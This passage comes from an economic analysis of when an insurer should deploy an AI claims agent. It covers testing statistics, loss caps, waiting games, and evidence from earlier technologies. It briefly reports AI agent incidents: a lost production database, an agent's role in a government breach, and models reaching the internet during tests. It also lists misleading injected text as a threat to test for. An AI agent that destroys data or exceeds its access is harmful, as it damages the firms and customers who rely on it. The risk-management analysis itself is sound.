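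These tests used the developers' own agents and differed greatly from claims work, so they don't show how often an insurer's agent would misbehave. They are better evidence of how long failures can go unnoticed, since two of the best-equipped AI companies took two to seven months to find failures in their own records. If a fault in the insurer's agent caused one extra wrong payment per hundred claims and went unnoticed for 54 days, it would affect about 300 of 29,600 claims and cost about $590,000.

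Slow detection also shortens the useful part of a delay. If other firms take as long as OpenAI did to report a failure, the insurer's one-year wait will end before it hears about anything that goes wrong in the last three months. If wrong payments are found only at an annual audit, the insurer will hear about almost none of those made during the wait.

### What incident lists leave out

Lists of AI incidents show how agents fail. An insurer can read the PocketOS entry and check its own access tokens the same afternoon. The lists can't show how often agents fail, because they don't record how often people use agents. Twenty bad incidents would be alarming if people had used agents 20,000 times, but reassuring if they had used them 20 million times.

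Anthropic's figures show how much a failure rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The first rate is over 2,500 times the second, mainly because most of the added transcripts gave a model no similar opportunity to do harm. Neither rate applies to an agent that an insurer deliberately connects to its payment system.

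Lists also overrepresent dramatic failures. The public knows about the failures at SaaStr and PocketOS because the companies' founders posted about them. An insurer that overpaid 300 customers would have little reason to do the same. The entries are often thin as well. The OECD marks its summary of the PocketOS case as AI-generated, and the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page relies on press reports.

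An insurer that wants to know an agent's error rate has to ask a supplier or another insurer how many claims the agent handled, how many of those somebody checked, and how many costly errors the checks found. If a supplier can provide only the number of errors, the insurer can't calculate a rate.

### How much a clean test proves

An agent that makes no costly errors in a test may still make them in use. If its true error rate is e, the chance that it gets n independent claims right is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

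(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 400 claims without a costly error, the insurer can put a 95% upper confidence limit of 3/400, or 0.75%, on the rate of such errors.

That happens to be the rate at which the agent earns nothing. An agent with an error rate of 0.75% would have a 5% chance of processing 400 claims without a costly error, and one with a rate of 0.25% would have a 37% chance. If the insurer initially thought the two rates equally likely, a clean test would raise the probability of the lower rate to 0.37/(0.37 + 0.05), or 88%. That is well above the 66% at which the insurer should commit now.

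But a good agent would also fail this test 63% of the time, so an insurer that insists on a perfect score will reject most good agents. A larger test that allows a few errors works better. The next table shows what the insurer could conclude from 2,000 claims. The insurer needs to gain at least $0.79 million a year to recover its spending.

| Costly errors in 2,000 claims | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Yearly gain at that limit |
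|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | $2.4 million |
| 5 | 0.53% | $0.9 million |
| 6 | 0.59% | $0.6 million |
| 15 | 1.15% | −$1.6 million |

With 2,000 claims, the insurer could accept up to five errors. An agent with an error rate of 0.75% would then pass only 0.3% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.25% would pass 62% of the time. With 4,000 claims, the insurer could accept up to 14 errors, and the better agent would pass 92% of the time. Whether the extra 2,000 claims are worth the handlers' time depends on how much the insurer would lose by turning away a good agent.

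All these limits assume the claims are independent and resemble future ones. Running 40 claims ten times each provides less evidence than running 400 different claims, because repeated runs of the same claim tend to fail together. The limits also assume the reviewers catch every costly error. If they catch only half, the upper limit after 400 apparently clean claims doubles to 1.5%.

### Rare, very large losses

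No affordable test can rule out a rare disaster. Suppose one claim in a million sets off a chain of wrong payments that costs the insurer $10 million. At 200,000 claims a year, the insurer should expect this once every five years, at an average cost of $2 million a year. That would cancel the yearly gain from an agent with an error rate of 0.25%.

A test of 400 claims has a 99.96% chance of containing none that trigger this flaw. To put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in a million, the insurer would need three million claims without a failure, which would take 15 years. Even five years of live use without a disaster would be weak evidence that the agent is safe, because an agent with this flaw has a 37% chance of causing none in that time.

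Average losses are misleading for the same reason. If a test finds ten errors that cost about $2,000 each, the insurer may budget $2,000 for every future error, although one very large loss could exceed thousands of ordinary ones combined.

Waiting another year for more test results does little about this. Limiting how much the agent can lose is more useful. If the claims system blocks further payments once the agent has paid out $500,000 more than usual, the same failure costs $500,000 instead of $10 million, and the average annual loss falls to $100,000. The insurer can test that block in an afternoon, without knowing what kind of failure would trigger it.

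### When every firm waits for another

A firm can learn about live failures without suffering them by waiting for other firms to go first, but if every firm waits, nobody learns anything. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale, 1994) analyses this problem. In the model, each firm knows a little about whether an investment is worthwhile and learns more by seeing who else invests. Firms therefore delay to watch one another, and investment can stop altogether even when it would have been profitable.

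The insurer's numbers show how this happens. Suppose ten identical insurers decide separately whether to commit, and one firm's experience would reveal the error rate to all of them. Each prefers to wait if it thinks the chance that another will go first is above 47%, and to commit if it thinks the chance is lower. The decisions are in equilibrium when each insurer commits with a probability of about 7%, which leaves a 50% chance that none does.

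With two insurers, the chance that neither commits is 28%. Adding firms makes the problem worse, because each firm has more others to rely on.

The ten insurers could do much better by cooperating. The insurer that goes first expects $0.79 million, while each of the other nine, which can decide with full information, expects $1.52 million. If each of the nine paid the first about $73,000, all ten would expect $1.45 million. In return, the first insurer would have to share its error counts, including the embarrassing ones.

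Real insurers differ more than those in the example. One with simple claims and a modern system risks less and may go first without being paid, but its results will be less useful to an insurer with complicated claims and an old system. A firm that plans to learn from others should find out which firms resemble it and whether any of them has a reason to go first.

### What compulsory reporting would change

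In November 2026 the Australian government announced an AI safety regulator and a requirement that AI companies report hacks and other serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that the regulator will be able to impose large fines and that developers will also have to let outside experts test their systems. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, including one that companies should report when their systems act in ways they were not built to.

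A duty to report quickly could help most with security failures. Tony Burke, Australia's cyber security minister, said AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. In the Medicare case, the agency didn't know about the weakness in its portal for 83 days.

Incident reporting would be less useful to an insurer trying to estimate p, the chance that its year of waiting reveals the error rate. The announced duty applies to companies that develop AI, so it may not cover an insurer whose agent underpays a few hundred claims. Even with a list of serious incidents, no one could calculate a rate without knowing how many times the agents were used. The government also doesn't plan to legislate until 2027, which is late for an insurer deciding now.

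Better reporting could make firms more reluctant to go first. In the example of ten insurers, suppose a firm's results become public only 60% of the time. Each insurer then commits with a probability of about 15%, and the chance that none commits is 19%. If every result becomes public, waiting is more attractive, so fewer insurers commit and the chance that none commits rises to 50%. The drop in commitments offsets the better reporting, and an insurer that waits has a 47% chance of learning the error rate in both cases.

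This exact cancellation depends on the insurers being identical. When some firms would go first anyway, reporting lets other firms learn from their experience without discouraging them from going first. A few firms probably would go first, since up to 9% of those in the Bank of England's survey expected to use agents for payments and other sensitive activities.

### When other people bear the harm

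Firms can also commit too early because some of the damage falls on others. The Medicare agent belonged to OpenAI, but Australian officials spent days investigating what it had done. Car rental firms had their bookings wiped out when PocketOS lost its database.

Suppose customers bear $1,500 of the $2,000 loss from each of the insurer's costly errors, perhaps because they never challenge a wrongly refused claim. The insurer then loses only $500 per error. It would gain $2.75 million a year from the better agent and $2.25 million from the worse one. It would connect either agent, so learning the error rate has no value to the insurer. Committing now is worth $6.48 million to it, compared with $4.48 million if it waits a year.

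Shifting losses to customers does not change the total. For the insurer and its customers together, committing now is still worth $0.79 million and waiting $1.52 million. By committing early, the insurer gains $2 million but leaves the two groups combined $0.73 million worse off. A much smaller shift would also change its decision, since committing now is better for the insurer once customers bear more than about $240 of each $2,000 loss.

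The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study this conflict in *Robust Technology Regulation*. In their model, a company developing a technology learns privately about its dangers, and a regulator doesn't know what the company will learn. A company that ignores part of the harm wants to go further than the regulator would. The danger is greatest when the harm comes as rare disasters, because each quiet period makes the company more confident, even though quiet periods are common for dangerous technologies too.

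Their solution is to let the company experiment up to a fixed limit and forbid it to go further, however confident it becomes. The regulator changes the limit only when its own knowledge changes. An insurer's board could do the same by capping the number of claims an agent may settle and letting someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings decide whether to raise the cap. The board should also add customers' losses to the $2,000, including those the insurer will never have to pay.

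### Whether time or use reveals the harm

Two theories of AI adoption reach opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt it, largely because they differ on how society learns about harm. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for gradual adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society learns over time whether a technology is dangerous, and if a disaster occurs, some industries that have adopted the technology can't stop using it. Faster progress can even justify slower adoption if the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity.

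Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), assumes that people discover harms by using the technology. If so, they learn nothing about harms by waiting, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner, while there is still time to respond. The argument for faster adoption is stronger when adopters can reverse their decision.

These assumptions lead to different estimates of the chance of a hidden flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that claims agents have a flaw that would cause a public disaster in half of all years. If the disaster could strike however few firms use agents, one year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of a flaw from 20% to 11%, and a second lowers it to 6%. If it can strike only through use and nobody uses agents, the estimate stays at 20% however long everyone waits. If a few firms use them, so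 that a flaw would cause a disaster in 5% of years instead of 50%, a year without one lowers the estimate only to 19%.

Gans's assumption fits most live failures of an agent in a core system better, because time alone won't reveal how the agent behaves when, for example, a claims system is slow to confirm a payment. But his conclusion depends on being able to respond, and an insurer can't fully undo the harm to a customer who sold a car because a claim was wrongly refused. That is a reason to learn from a small number of claims, even if it takes longer.

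Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning. Use reveals some dangers, time reveals others, and some side effects appear only after enough of both. They recommend that the regulator limit how fast use may grow and adjust the limit as information arrives. Claims disputes are an example of harm that takes both use and time to appear. An agent has to refuse some claims before anyone can sue, and a court may take two years to decide whether the agent was right.

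An insurer can apply the same distinction to each kind of failure it fears.

| Possible cause of costly errors | What a year of waiting would reveal | What would reveal it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A weak model | Much, if the insurer tests new models on old claims | The same tests on today's models |
| Rare clauses | Little | A test with extra claims that involve those clauses |
| The old claims system | Almost nothing | Live use on that system |
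| Text written to mislead the agent | Something, if other firms report it | Deliberate attacks in a test, then live use |
| Excess permissions | Nothing | A review of the agent's access rights |
| Errors nobody complains about | Little, unless other firms publish audits | Live use followed by an audit |

If the insurer's main doubt is about the model, it may reasonably put p at 60% or more and wait. If its main doubt is about its own claims system, p is close to zero, so the insurer needs a limited trial on real claims instead.

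## Estimating what delay costs

An insurer that waits for information loses the savings its agent would have made in the meantime. It also starts learning to work with agents a year later, and rivals may win some of its customers. The calculation so far includes only the lost savings, and waiting comes out ahead by $0.73 million. The other two costs would have to total more than that to reverse the decision.

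### Three costs, each counted once

The insurer can use the net cost of delay it has already calculated, $0.64 million, as the savings forgone. That figure allows for costly errors and for paying for integration a year later. The agent saves $3 million a year, but a manager who gives the board that number as the cost of delay overstates it by a factor of almost five.

The cost of postponing learning is harder to estimate. Suppose the insurer learns enough from each year of use to save another $1 a claim, so that savings rise from $15 a claim in the first year to $19 in the fifth. If it starts a year late, it loses the $19 year rather than the $15 year, because the claims system is due for replacement at the end of year five. The extra savings add $1.37 million to the value of committing now but only $0.40 million to the value of waiting. The difference of $0.97 million exceeds the $0.73 million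 advantage that waiting would otherwise have, so the insurer should commit now. The two choices break even if each year of experience adds about 75 cents to the savings per claim.

That figure includes only what the insurer can't learn any other way. A late starter begins further along if it can hire someone who has run a claims agent elsewhere, or if the supplier builds its customers' lessons into the product. The insurer can ask the supplier how much its customers save on average in each year of use, and check how much its own handlers sped up in the year after its last system change.

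A difficult first year has the opposite effect. If disruption costs the insurer $1 million in the first year of use, whenever that year comes, committing now is worth −$0.12 million and waiting is worth $1.10 million. The disruption is in effect an extra sunk cost, which an insurer that waits pays only if the agent proves good.

To estimate the cost of losing customers to rivals, the insurer needs the number who would leave because of the delay, the yearly profit on each, and how long they would stay away. It could easily count the same money twice. If a rival used its agent's savings to cut prices, an insurer with its own agent could match the cut, but it would pay for it out of the $15 a claim that the calculation already treats as profit. The insurer therefore can't count in full both the savings and the customers it would keep by spending them. Customers who leave because the rival settles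 claims faster are a separate cost, since matching that speed would not use up the savings.

### A race between two insurers

Preemption means investing early so that a rival cannot take the advantage first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) worked out the outcome of such a race in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. Each firm loses profit by waiting, but the technology may become cheaper to adopt, a trade-off described in *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981).

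The following figures are invented and separate from the main example. Two insurers compete for the same customers. While only one has an agent, it gains $3 million a year, partly at the expense of its rival, which loses $0.5 million a year. Once both have agents, each gains $1 million a year, until the end of year 13. The cost of connecting an agent falls every year and reaches $4.1 million at the start of year six. That is the best time for the second insurer to connect its agent, no matter when the first one did. The table ignores discounting.

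| First insurer commits at the start of | Its cost | First insurer's total gain | Second insurer's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | $22.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.4 million |
| Year two | $16.0 million | $4.0 million | $1.9 million |
| Year three | $11.5 million | $5.5 million | $2.4 million |
| Year four | $8.3 million | $5.7 million | $2.9 million |
| Year five | $5.9 million | $5.1 million | $3.4 million |

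An insurer that was sure of being first would commit in year four and gain $5.7 million. But a rival that expects this can commit in year three and gain $5.5 million instead of $2.9 million. The first insurer would then do better to commit in year two and gain $4.0 million instead of $2.4 million. Neither wants to commit first at the start of year one, because the one that committed second would gain more.

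If the insurers can move on any date, the first moves about two months into year one, when moving first and moving second each yield a gain of about $1.5 million. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization. The threat of preemption removes the whole advantage of being first, and the leader gains about a quarter of what it would have gained by moving at its preferred time. A board that fears a rival will move first has a reason to hurry, but also a reason to expect less from the project.

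Both insurers would do better to wait until year seven, when connecting costs $2.8 million and each would gain $4.2 million. They can't rely on each other to wait, because either could gain $5.7 million by connecting first in year four. If being first were worth less than $4.2 million, neither would have a reason to connect early. Fudenberg and Tirole show that late adoption by both firms is then a possible outcome. They also show that the equal split holds for two firms but not in general for more.

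In the race, both insurers know that the agent works. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys models in which firms are unsure whether a new technology works, including one where everyone learns the answer from the first firm's experience. In that model, firms still race if success is likely, but each prefers to go second if success is unlikely enough. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) attributes this change to information spilling over from the first adopter.

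Suppose, in the example, that a bad agent earns nothing and the second insurer connects an agent only after seeing the first insurer succeed. With a 50% chance of success, an insurer that goes first in year four expects to lose $1.3 million, while the second expects to gain about $1.5 million. Going first in that year is better only if the chance of success is above 75%. The insurer in the main example puts the chance of a good agent at 50%, so its position is closer to a waiting game than a race, provided it can see how its rivals' agents perform.

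### Whether a lead in agents would last

In the race example, the first insurer can be the only adopter for years because following quickly is so expensive for its rival. A firm that buys its agent from a supplier has less protection, since the supplier will sell the same agent to the firm's rivals.

The typical firm adopts AI mostly by renting software, which its competitors can rent too. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 American finance executives conducted near the end of 2025. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones.

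Being first can still be worthwhile if customers are scarce and slow to return to the market. A hospital group that signs a five-year insurance contract can't switch until it ends, however good another insurer's AI agent is. A driver with annual car insurance can switch after a year, though some drivers never compare prices and so stay with their current insurer.

Exclusive data could also protect a lead, but an insurer that waits still has its past claims and can use them to test or instruct an agent it connects later. Only live use produces records of the agent's mistakes and the handlers' corrections. These records are useful, but they lose some of their value when the model changes, and rivals also benefit if the supplier uses them to improve its product.

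Network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, are weak for a claims agent. A policyholder gains nothing when the same agent handles another policyholder's claim. Network effects could matter more for a company that runs a marketplace or a payment network, where an early agent might attract sellers, who then attract buyers.

Rivals would probably find it hardest to copy a workforce that knows which claims to give the agent and how to catch its mistakes. An insurer that has already included this knowledge in its cents-per-claim estimate of the value of learning would count it twice by adding it again as a competitive advantage.

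Hoppe also describes a model that supports moving early even though the technology keeps improving. Quality rises over time at no cost to the firms, much as a supplier's agent improves at no cost to the insurer. The firms still race because a period as the only seller is worth more than having the better product later. This would apply to the insurer only if moving early gave it such a period, and customers who dislike its rival's agent can already buy insurance elsewhere.

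### The case for moving now

In *The Second Mover Advantage*, Levin, Tretiakov and Wagner (2026) argue for investing immediately. They work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which earns fees from AI projects, so their warnings about delay are also a sales argument. Their case is more careful than most because they concede that the first companies to invest overpaid for technology that wasn't ready.

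They argue that the balance has since changed. The price of running a capable model fell from about $30 per million tokens (the word fragments suppliers bill by) in 2021 to 25 cents or less, and the time to build a system for a large company fell from about 18 months to three to six. They write that the technology now pays, but that only 5% of companies capture value from it at scale, so a company can still stand out. They expect everyone to have the same capabilities from 2027. A company that waits until then will save a little on the price but face a competitive gap that "does not come back down".

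Much of this is plausible, and a company that has put off every decision since 2023 should take it seriously. But the consultants call the curves that place the best moment in 2025–26 "directionally illustrative". They drew the curves to illustrate their argument and did not estimate them from data. Their date for the window closing is therefore a forecast with no published error margin.

Their strongest business figure is that companies that have integrated AI strategically are more than four times as likely to report a significant effect on profit as companies still running early pilots. But many of the second group may have stopped at a pilot because it went badly, in which case scaling up would have made their results worse.

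Two parts of the argument are also in tension. If every company can buy the same capability at the same cost in 2027, a late buyer catches up unless it has lost something in the meantime that it can't recover, such as customers on long contracts. And if the time to build a system has fallen as far as the consultants say, early experience is less valuable, because latecomers can learn in months what took the pioneers more than a year.

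Even the consultants think the best timing varies by department. They see the opportunity in software development as at its peak now, and the one in customer service as still open but closing quickly. For finance, human resources and procurement, they put the best moment 18 to 36 months away and recommend preparing data and starting structured deployment in the meantime.

An argument for waiting could justify waiting forever. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* describes an "AI waiting paradox", in which faster progress makes AI more valuable but also strengthens the incentive to postpone commitment. An insurer can avoid this by repeating the calculation each year with new figures. Once it knows the error rate, for instance, most of its reason to wait is gone.

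### What early adopters have gained so far

If waiting were already dangerous, early adopters should be pulling ahead of similar companies. Rice and Guerrini (2026) tested this on 13,331 listed firms worldwide in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, a paper presented at a Bank of Finland conference in June. They used a language model to search 340,361 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, for signs that a company was actually using or investing in AI. The model's labels matched human labels on 87% of 500 test sentences.

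A company counted as an adopter after two consecutive quarters with such signs. Rice and Guerrini matched each of 1,296 adopters with a company that never adopted, choosing the one in the same sector and quarter that was most similar in size, growth, profit margins and debt. The table shows how much faster or slower the adopters grew than their matches, in percentage points a year.

| Yearly growth in | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
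|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 (not significant) | −0.7 |
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 (not significant) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (weakly significant) |

Adopters fell behind other firms before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Since then they have hired more slowly and may have become more productive, but there is no clear sign that they took business from other firms. The data don't rule this out, because the standard error on revenue growth implies a 95% interval from about −0.9 to +2.4 percentage points a year, which includes an advantage of two points, and that would be large.

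The study covers every kind of AI, including AI that companies sell. Managers may also exaggerate on earnings calls. A company that was already planning job cuts might start talking about AI at the same time, and pairing companies by their past accounts cannot correct for this. Interest rates also rose and technology shares slumped in the later period.

The pairing matters because well-run companies tend to adopt new technology early. Suppose half of firms are well run and grow 5% a year, the other half are badly run and grow 2%, and AI has no effect on growth. If 60% of the well-run firms and 20% of the badly run ones adopt AI, adopters will grow 4.25% a year on average and non-adopters 3%. A consultant who surveyed these firms might conclude that waiting lowers growth by 1.25 percentage points a year.

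Rice and Guerrini found that adopters were larger and growing faster before they adopted. In an earlier version of the study, a simple comparison showed almost no effect on employment. A fall of about one percentage point a year in employment growth appeared only after the pairing.

Yu and colleagues looked more closely at large American companies, and their figures need the same caution. Outside the technology sector, companies that had put AI into specific products or processes, but did not yet stress financial results, had profit margins 2.7 points lower than when they had no AI. Companies with deep integration had margins 12.6 points higher. But the deep-integration group contains only 19 cases, and the 2.7-point drop is no longer statistically significant once the comparison allows for each sector's good and bad years. They found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee.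 They also suggest that the companies with most to gain may have adopted AI most aggressively, and that highly valued companies are more likely to adopt it.

In that study, no insurer in the S&P 500 had deeply integrated AI in 2025, and 8.7% had reached the stage below, using it in production with explicit financial goals. An insurer that waited in 2026 was probably not far behind many of its large competitors, though the study ended before the latest agents came out.

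Executives report small effects. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, working with central banks to reach a representative sample. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. If they are right, an average firm that falls one year behind loses about half a percent of productivity. Larger and more productive firms were again more likely to use AI.

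Baslandze and colleagues calculated an average productivity gain of 0.6% in 2025 from the changes in revenue and employment that finance executives attributed to AI. The executives' direct estimates were higher, perhaps because sales take time to catch up or because executives overrate a technology they have just paid for. The gains came mostly from better products and from reaching or serving more customers. This slightly favours moving early, since a rival that uses AI to win customers is more dangerous than one that uses it to cut costs.

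Surveys by firms that sell advice give a wider range of answers. The Belfer Center's *The AI Value Levers* reviews several of them alongside 30 interviews with executives. McKinsey found that AI had raised operating profit at 39% of companies, mostly by less than 5%. Deloitte found cost savings at 40% and higher revenue at 20%. A survey by the Wharton School and a consultancy found that 74% had a positive return on generative AI, but one of its authors said the figures were "best seen as reflecting the 'vibe.'" An insurer should not use these figures in its calculation.

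None of these studies isolates the effect of agents with access to core systems, which very few companies used during the years covered. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that companies without AI had already fallen far behind by 2025, but it is much weaker on whether they will fall far behind by 2028.

### What share and bond prices imply

Stock and bond investors, who have to judge companies' futures, reacted to generative AI in opposite ways. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,245 bonds issued by 800 American companies from 2021 to 2024. It measures each company's exposure by the share of its employees' tasks that generative AI could take over or assist. After ChatGPT's release, borrowing costs for more exposed companies rose relative to those for less exposed ones, by 6 to 8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage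 point) for each standard deviation of exposure. Other research had found that the same companies' shares rose.

Gandhi and colleagues explain this using the idea of a real option. ChatGPT gave exposed companies the right to reorganise their workforce around AI, but nobody knew what reorganising would cost, how likely it was to succeed or how much it would save. Such an option can raise a company's average value while making bad outcomes worse.

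An example shows why shareholders and lenders then disagree. A company is worth $100 million and owes $80 million, so its shares are worth $20 million. Reorganising would make it worth either $140 million or $70 million, with equal odds, raising its average value to $105 million. Shareholders would have $60 million or nothing, an average of $30 million, so they gain. Lenders would get back $80 million or $70 million, an average of $75 million, so they demand a higher interest rate.

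Other results fit this account. Share options became more expensive for exposed companies, analysts disagreed more about their earnings, and the bond effect was larger for companies with weak finances and smaller for those with strong governance. Gandhi and colleagues set the amount of uncertainty in the model to match the size of the bond effect, so that match is not extra evidence.

These prices don't show when a company should use its option. The study measures exposure by what a company's employees do, so a company with many exposed employees counts as exposed even if it has adopted nothing. Higher share prices suggest that the opportunity is valuable, and an opportunity can be valuable because its owner can wait. If the explanation is right, investors were unsure about the same things as the insurer, which is a reason to learn more before spending money that can't be recovered. However,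 the study excludes financial companies, so it provides no direct evidence on insurers.

A heavily indebted company has another reason to be careful. Its shareholders may favour an early, risky commitment because lenders would bear part of the loss if it failed, much as customers bear part of the cost of wrong decisions on claims.

### How many customers the insurer can afford to lose

Suppose the insurer has two million customers and earns $40 a year from each, and one in ten customers makes a claim each year. If a customer leaves at the end of year one because a rival's agent settles claims faster, and stays away until the end of year five, the insurer loses $40 a year for four years, a loss worth $115 today. If the customer returns after a year, the loss is worth $33 today.

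Waiting is no longer worthwhile once the expected loss from customers leaving for rivals exceeds $0.73 million in today's money. That loss may depend on how good agents turn out to be, since a rival with a bad agent wouldn't attract customers with it. If so, the loss has only a 50% chance of occurring, and twice as many customers would have to leave for the expected loss to reach $0.73 million.

| Lost customers stay away for | Break-even if they leave whether agents are good or bad | Break-even if they leave only when agents are good |
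|---|---|---|
| One year | 22,000 (1.1%) | 44,000 (2.2%) |
| Four years | 6,300 (0.3%) | 12,600 (0.6%) |

These are small numbers for a company with two million customers. The agent is a small project relative to the whole business, so even a slight effect on customer loyalty can outweigh the value of what the insurer would learn by waiting. The earnings-call study can't rule out an effect of this size. Levin and colleagues forecast that European carmakers that are slow to use generative AI could lose about 7% of their revenue by 2030. That projection comes from BCG and OpenAI and covers a different industry, but a loss a tenth as large would change the insurer's decision if the lost customers didn't return.

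The insurer should therefore ask how a rival's agent would persuade customers to switch. A good agent earns $2 million a year, so a rival of the same size that passed all of it on to customers could cut each premium by $1 a year, which few people would notice. Paying a claim in an hour instead of two weeks is a better reason to switch, but only one customer in ten makes a claim in a given year, and the others may never hear about it. If agents turn out to be bad, customers could instead leave rivals that wrongly refuse claims.

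For ordinary car or home insurance, a loss of 0.6% in one year because of a rival's claims agent seems unlikely but possible. It is more likely where a few brokers or large employers choose the insurer for thousands of people and compare settlement times before each renewal, so one lost contract could exceed the limit.

The costs of delay also add together. If each year of experience would save the insurer another 50 cents a claim, postponing that learning offsets $0.49 million of the $0.73 million. The break-even number of lost customers, assuming they leave for four years and only when agents are good, then falls from 12,600 to about 4,200.

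The insurer can track the loss as it happens instead of guessing it a year in advance. It can compare each month's renewals with those of earlier years, ask departing customers and brokers for their reasons, and bring the decision forward if they start to cite claims service. It has to act well before the losses reach the limit, because connecting an agent takes months and customers will keep leaving in the meantime.

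## What earlier enterprise technologies show about timing

The insurer's estimates of what it would learn and lose by waiting are largely guesses. Earlier technologies offer a check on them because researchers can see how firms that moved early and firms that waited fared. The closest precedent is a group of banks that had to decide in 1987 when to let customers pay in shops with a debit card.

### A bank network that had reason to wait

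Yankee 24, an electronic network shared by banks in New England, could add a service that took the price of a purchase straight from a shopper's bank account, but nobody knew how quickly shops and customers would adopt it. Benaroch and Kauffman (1999), in *A Case for Using Real Options Pricing Analysis to Evaluate Information Technology*, reconstructed the decision with the Black–Scholes model, the standard formula for pricing share options. They used these inputs, with both values of receipts discounted to 1987.

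| Input | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of entering the market | $400,000 |
| Value of net receipts if the network enters at once | $323,000 |
| Value of net receipts if it enters three years later | $387,000 |
| Volatility of that value | 50% a year |
| Risk-free interest rate | 7% |

Immediate entry had a net present value of −$77,000. The right to enter three years later was worth $153,000, more than the right to enter after any other delay they compared. They therefore recommended entry in 1990. Receipts were worth more after a delay because few shoppers would have used the service in its first years, while the network would still have paid to run and promote it.

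Most of the benefit of waiting came from this growth in the market. Suppose the network had committed in 1987 to entering in 1990 no matter what happened. Discounted at 7%, the $400,000 cost would have been $324,000 in 1987, so the plan would have been worth $63,000, or $140,000 more than entering at once. The right to cancel if debit cards failed to catch on added another $90,000.

The 50% volatility is a judgement, but the decision doesn't depend on it. At 25%, the right to wait would still have been worth $97,000. The forecast of market growth matters much more, and hindsight could easily have influenced it. Benaroch and Kauffman did their analysis about a decade after the decision, when debit cards had already succeeded. A forecaster in 1987 might have chosen 1988 or 1995 as the best date.

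The insurer has 200,000 claims a year from the start, so it has no growing market to wait for. Its case for waiting depends more on what it will learn.

### Banks that installed cash machines first

Cash machines are the best evidence that moving early can bring a lasting advantage. *Rewards to Investors in Innovative Information Technology Applications* (Dos Santos and Peffers, 1995) followed 2,534 American banks from 1971 to 1983. Banks that installed machines between 1971 and 1973 gained market share and kept it for a long time, while those that installed them between 1974 and 1979 gained none. A bank that waited three years to see whether customers would use the machines therefore missed the gain in market share.

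Peffers and Dos Santos (1996), in *Performance effects of innovative IT applications over time*, found that the benefits were very small at first and grew rapidly after a few years. *Information technology impact on performance*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, reports a lag of more than four years. Such a lag would make the insurer's project unprofitable, because its agent has only five years to run. Even if a good agent earned its $2 million in the fifth year alone, that gain would be worth $1.24 million today, against an integration cost of $3 million.

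The gains also depended on the bank and its market. The dissertation found that among the earliest adopters, the largest banks gained the most market share and income. *The Effects of Early Adoption of Information Technology* (Dos Santos and Peffers, 1991) found market share gains only in states with certain banking regulations.

One possible explanation is that early adopters had more machines. *The Returns to Early Adoption of Information Technologies* (Gómez and Palomas, 2024) tests this on Spanish savings banks between 1988 and 2004. It counts 11 of 76 banks as early adopters because they had machines by 1981, when Spain's savings banks ran only 169 in total. The table gives the average number of machines per branch and the extra profit that early adopters earned from them.

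| Period | Early adopters | Late adopters | Extra yearly profit, as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1991 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.16 percentage points |
| 2000–2004 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 0.33 percentage points |

The late adopters almost caught up with the early adopters in number of machines, but not in profit. The differences in profit were large compared with the banks' average pre-tax profit of 1.09% of assets. In the second period, only 9% of the early adopters' extra profit came from having more machines. The rest came from earning more per machine, which Gómez and Palomas take as evidence that learning to use the technology cannot explain a lasting advantage.

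The researchers tested whether reputation, good locations, specialised assets or network effects explained the early adopters' advantage, but none did, and they found no other explanation. Part of the growth in the estimated advantage comes from their method, which assumes that each machine earned an early adopter the same extra amount every year, so the estimate had to grow as banks added machines.

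The early adopters may also have been better banks to begin with. Gómez and Palomas used several statistical corrections for this, and the result held under all of them, though they still see a moderate risk that something they didn't measure explains it. With only 11 early adopters, a few exceptional banks could strongly affect the result.

Spanish banks that adopted cash machines early earned more income than those that adopted them late, but were no more efficient. Bank customers used the machines every week, whereas an insurer's claims agent mainly saves the insurer money, and most policyholders don't encounter it in a given year. The cash-machine evidence therefore supports early investment most strongly for agents that customers notice and would switch suppliers to get.

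### Why large computer users moved late

Companies' shift from mainframes to client/server systems in the early 1990s more closely resembles connecting an agent to a core system. Large organisations ran their main systems on mainframes, big central computers that did almost all the work. Client/server systems divided the work between desktop computers and smaller shared machines called servers, and were supposed to make software easier to use and quicker to change.

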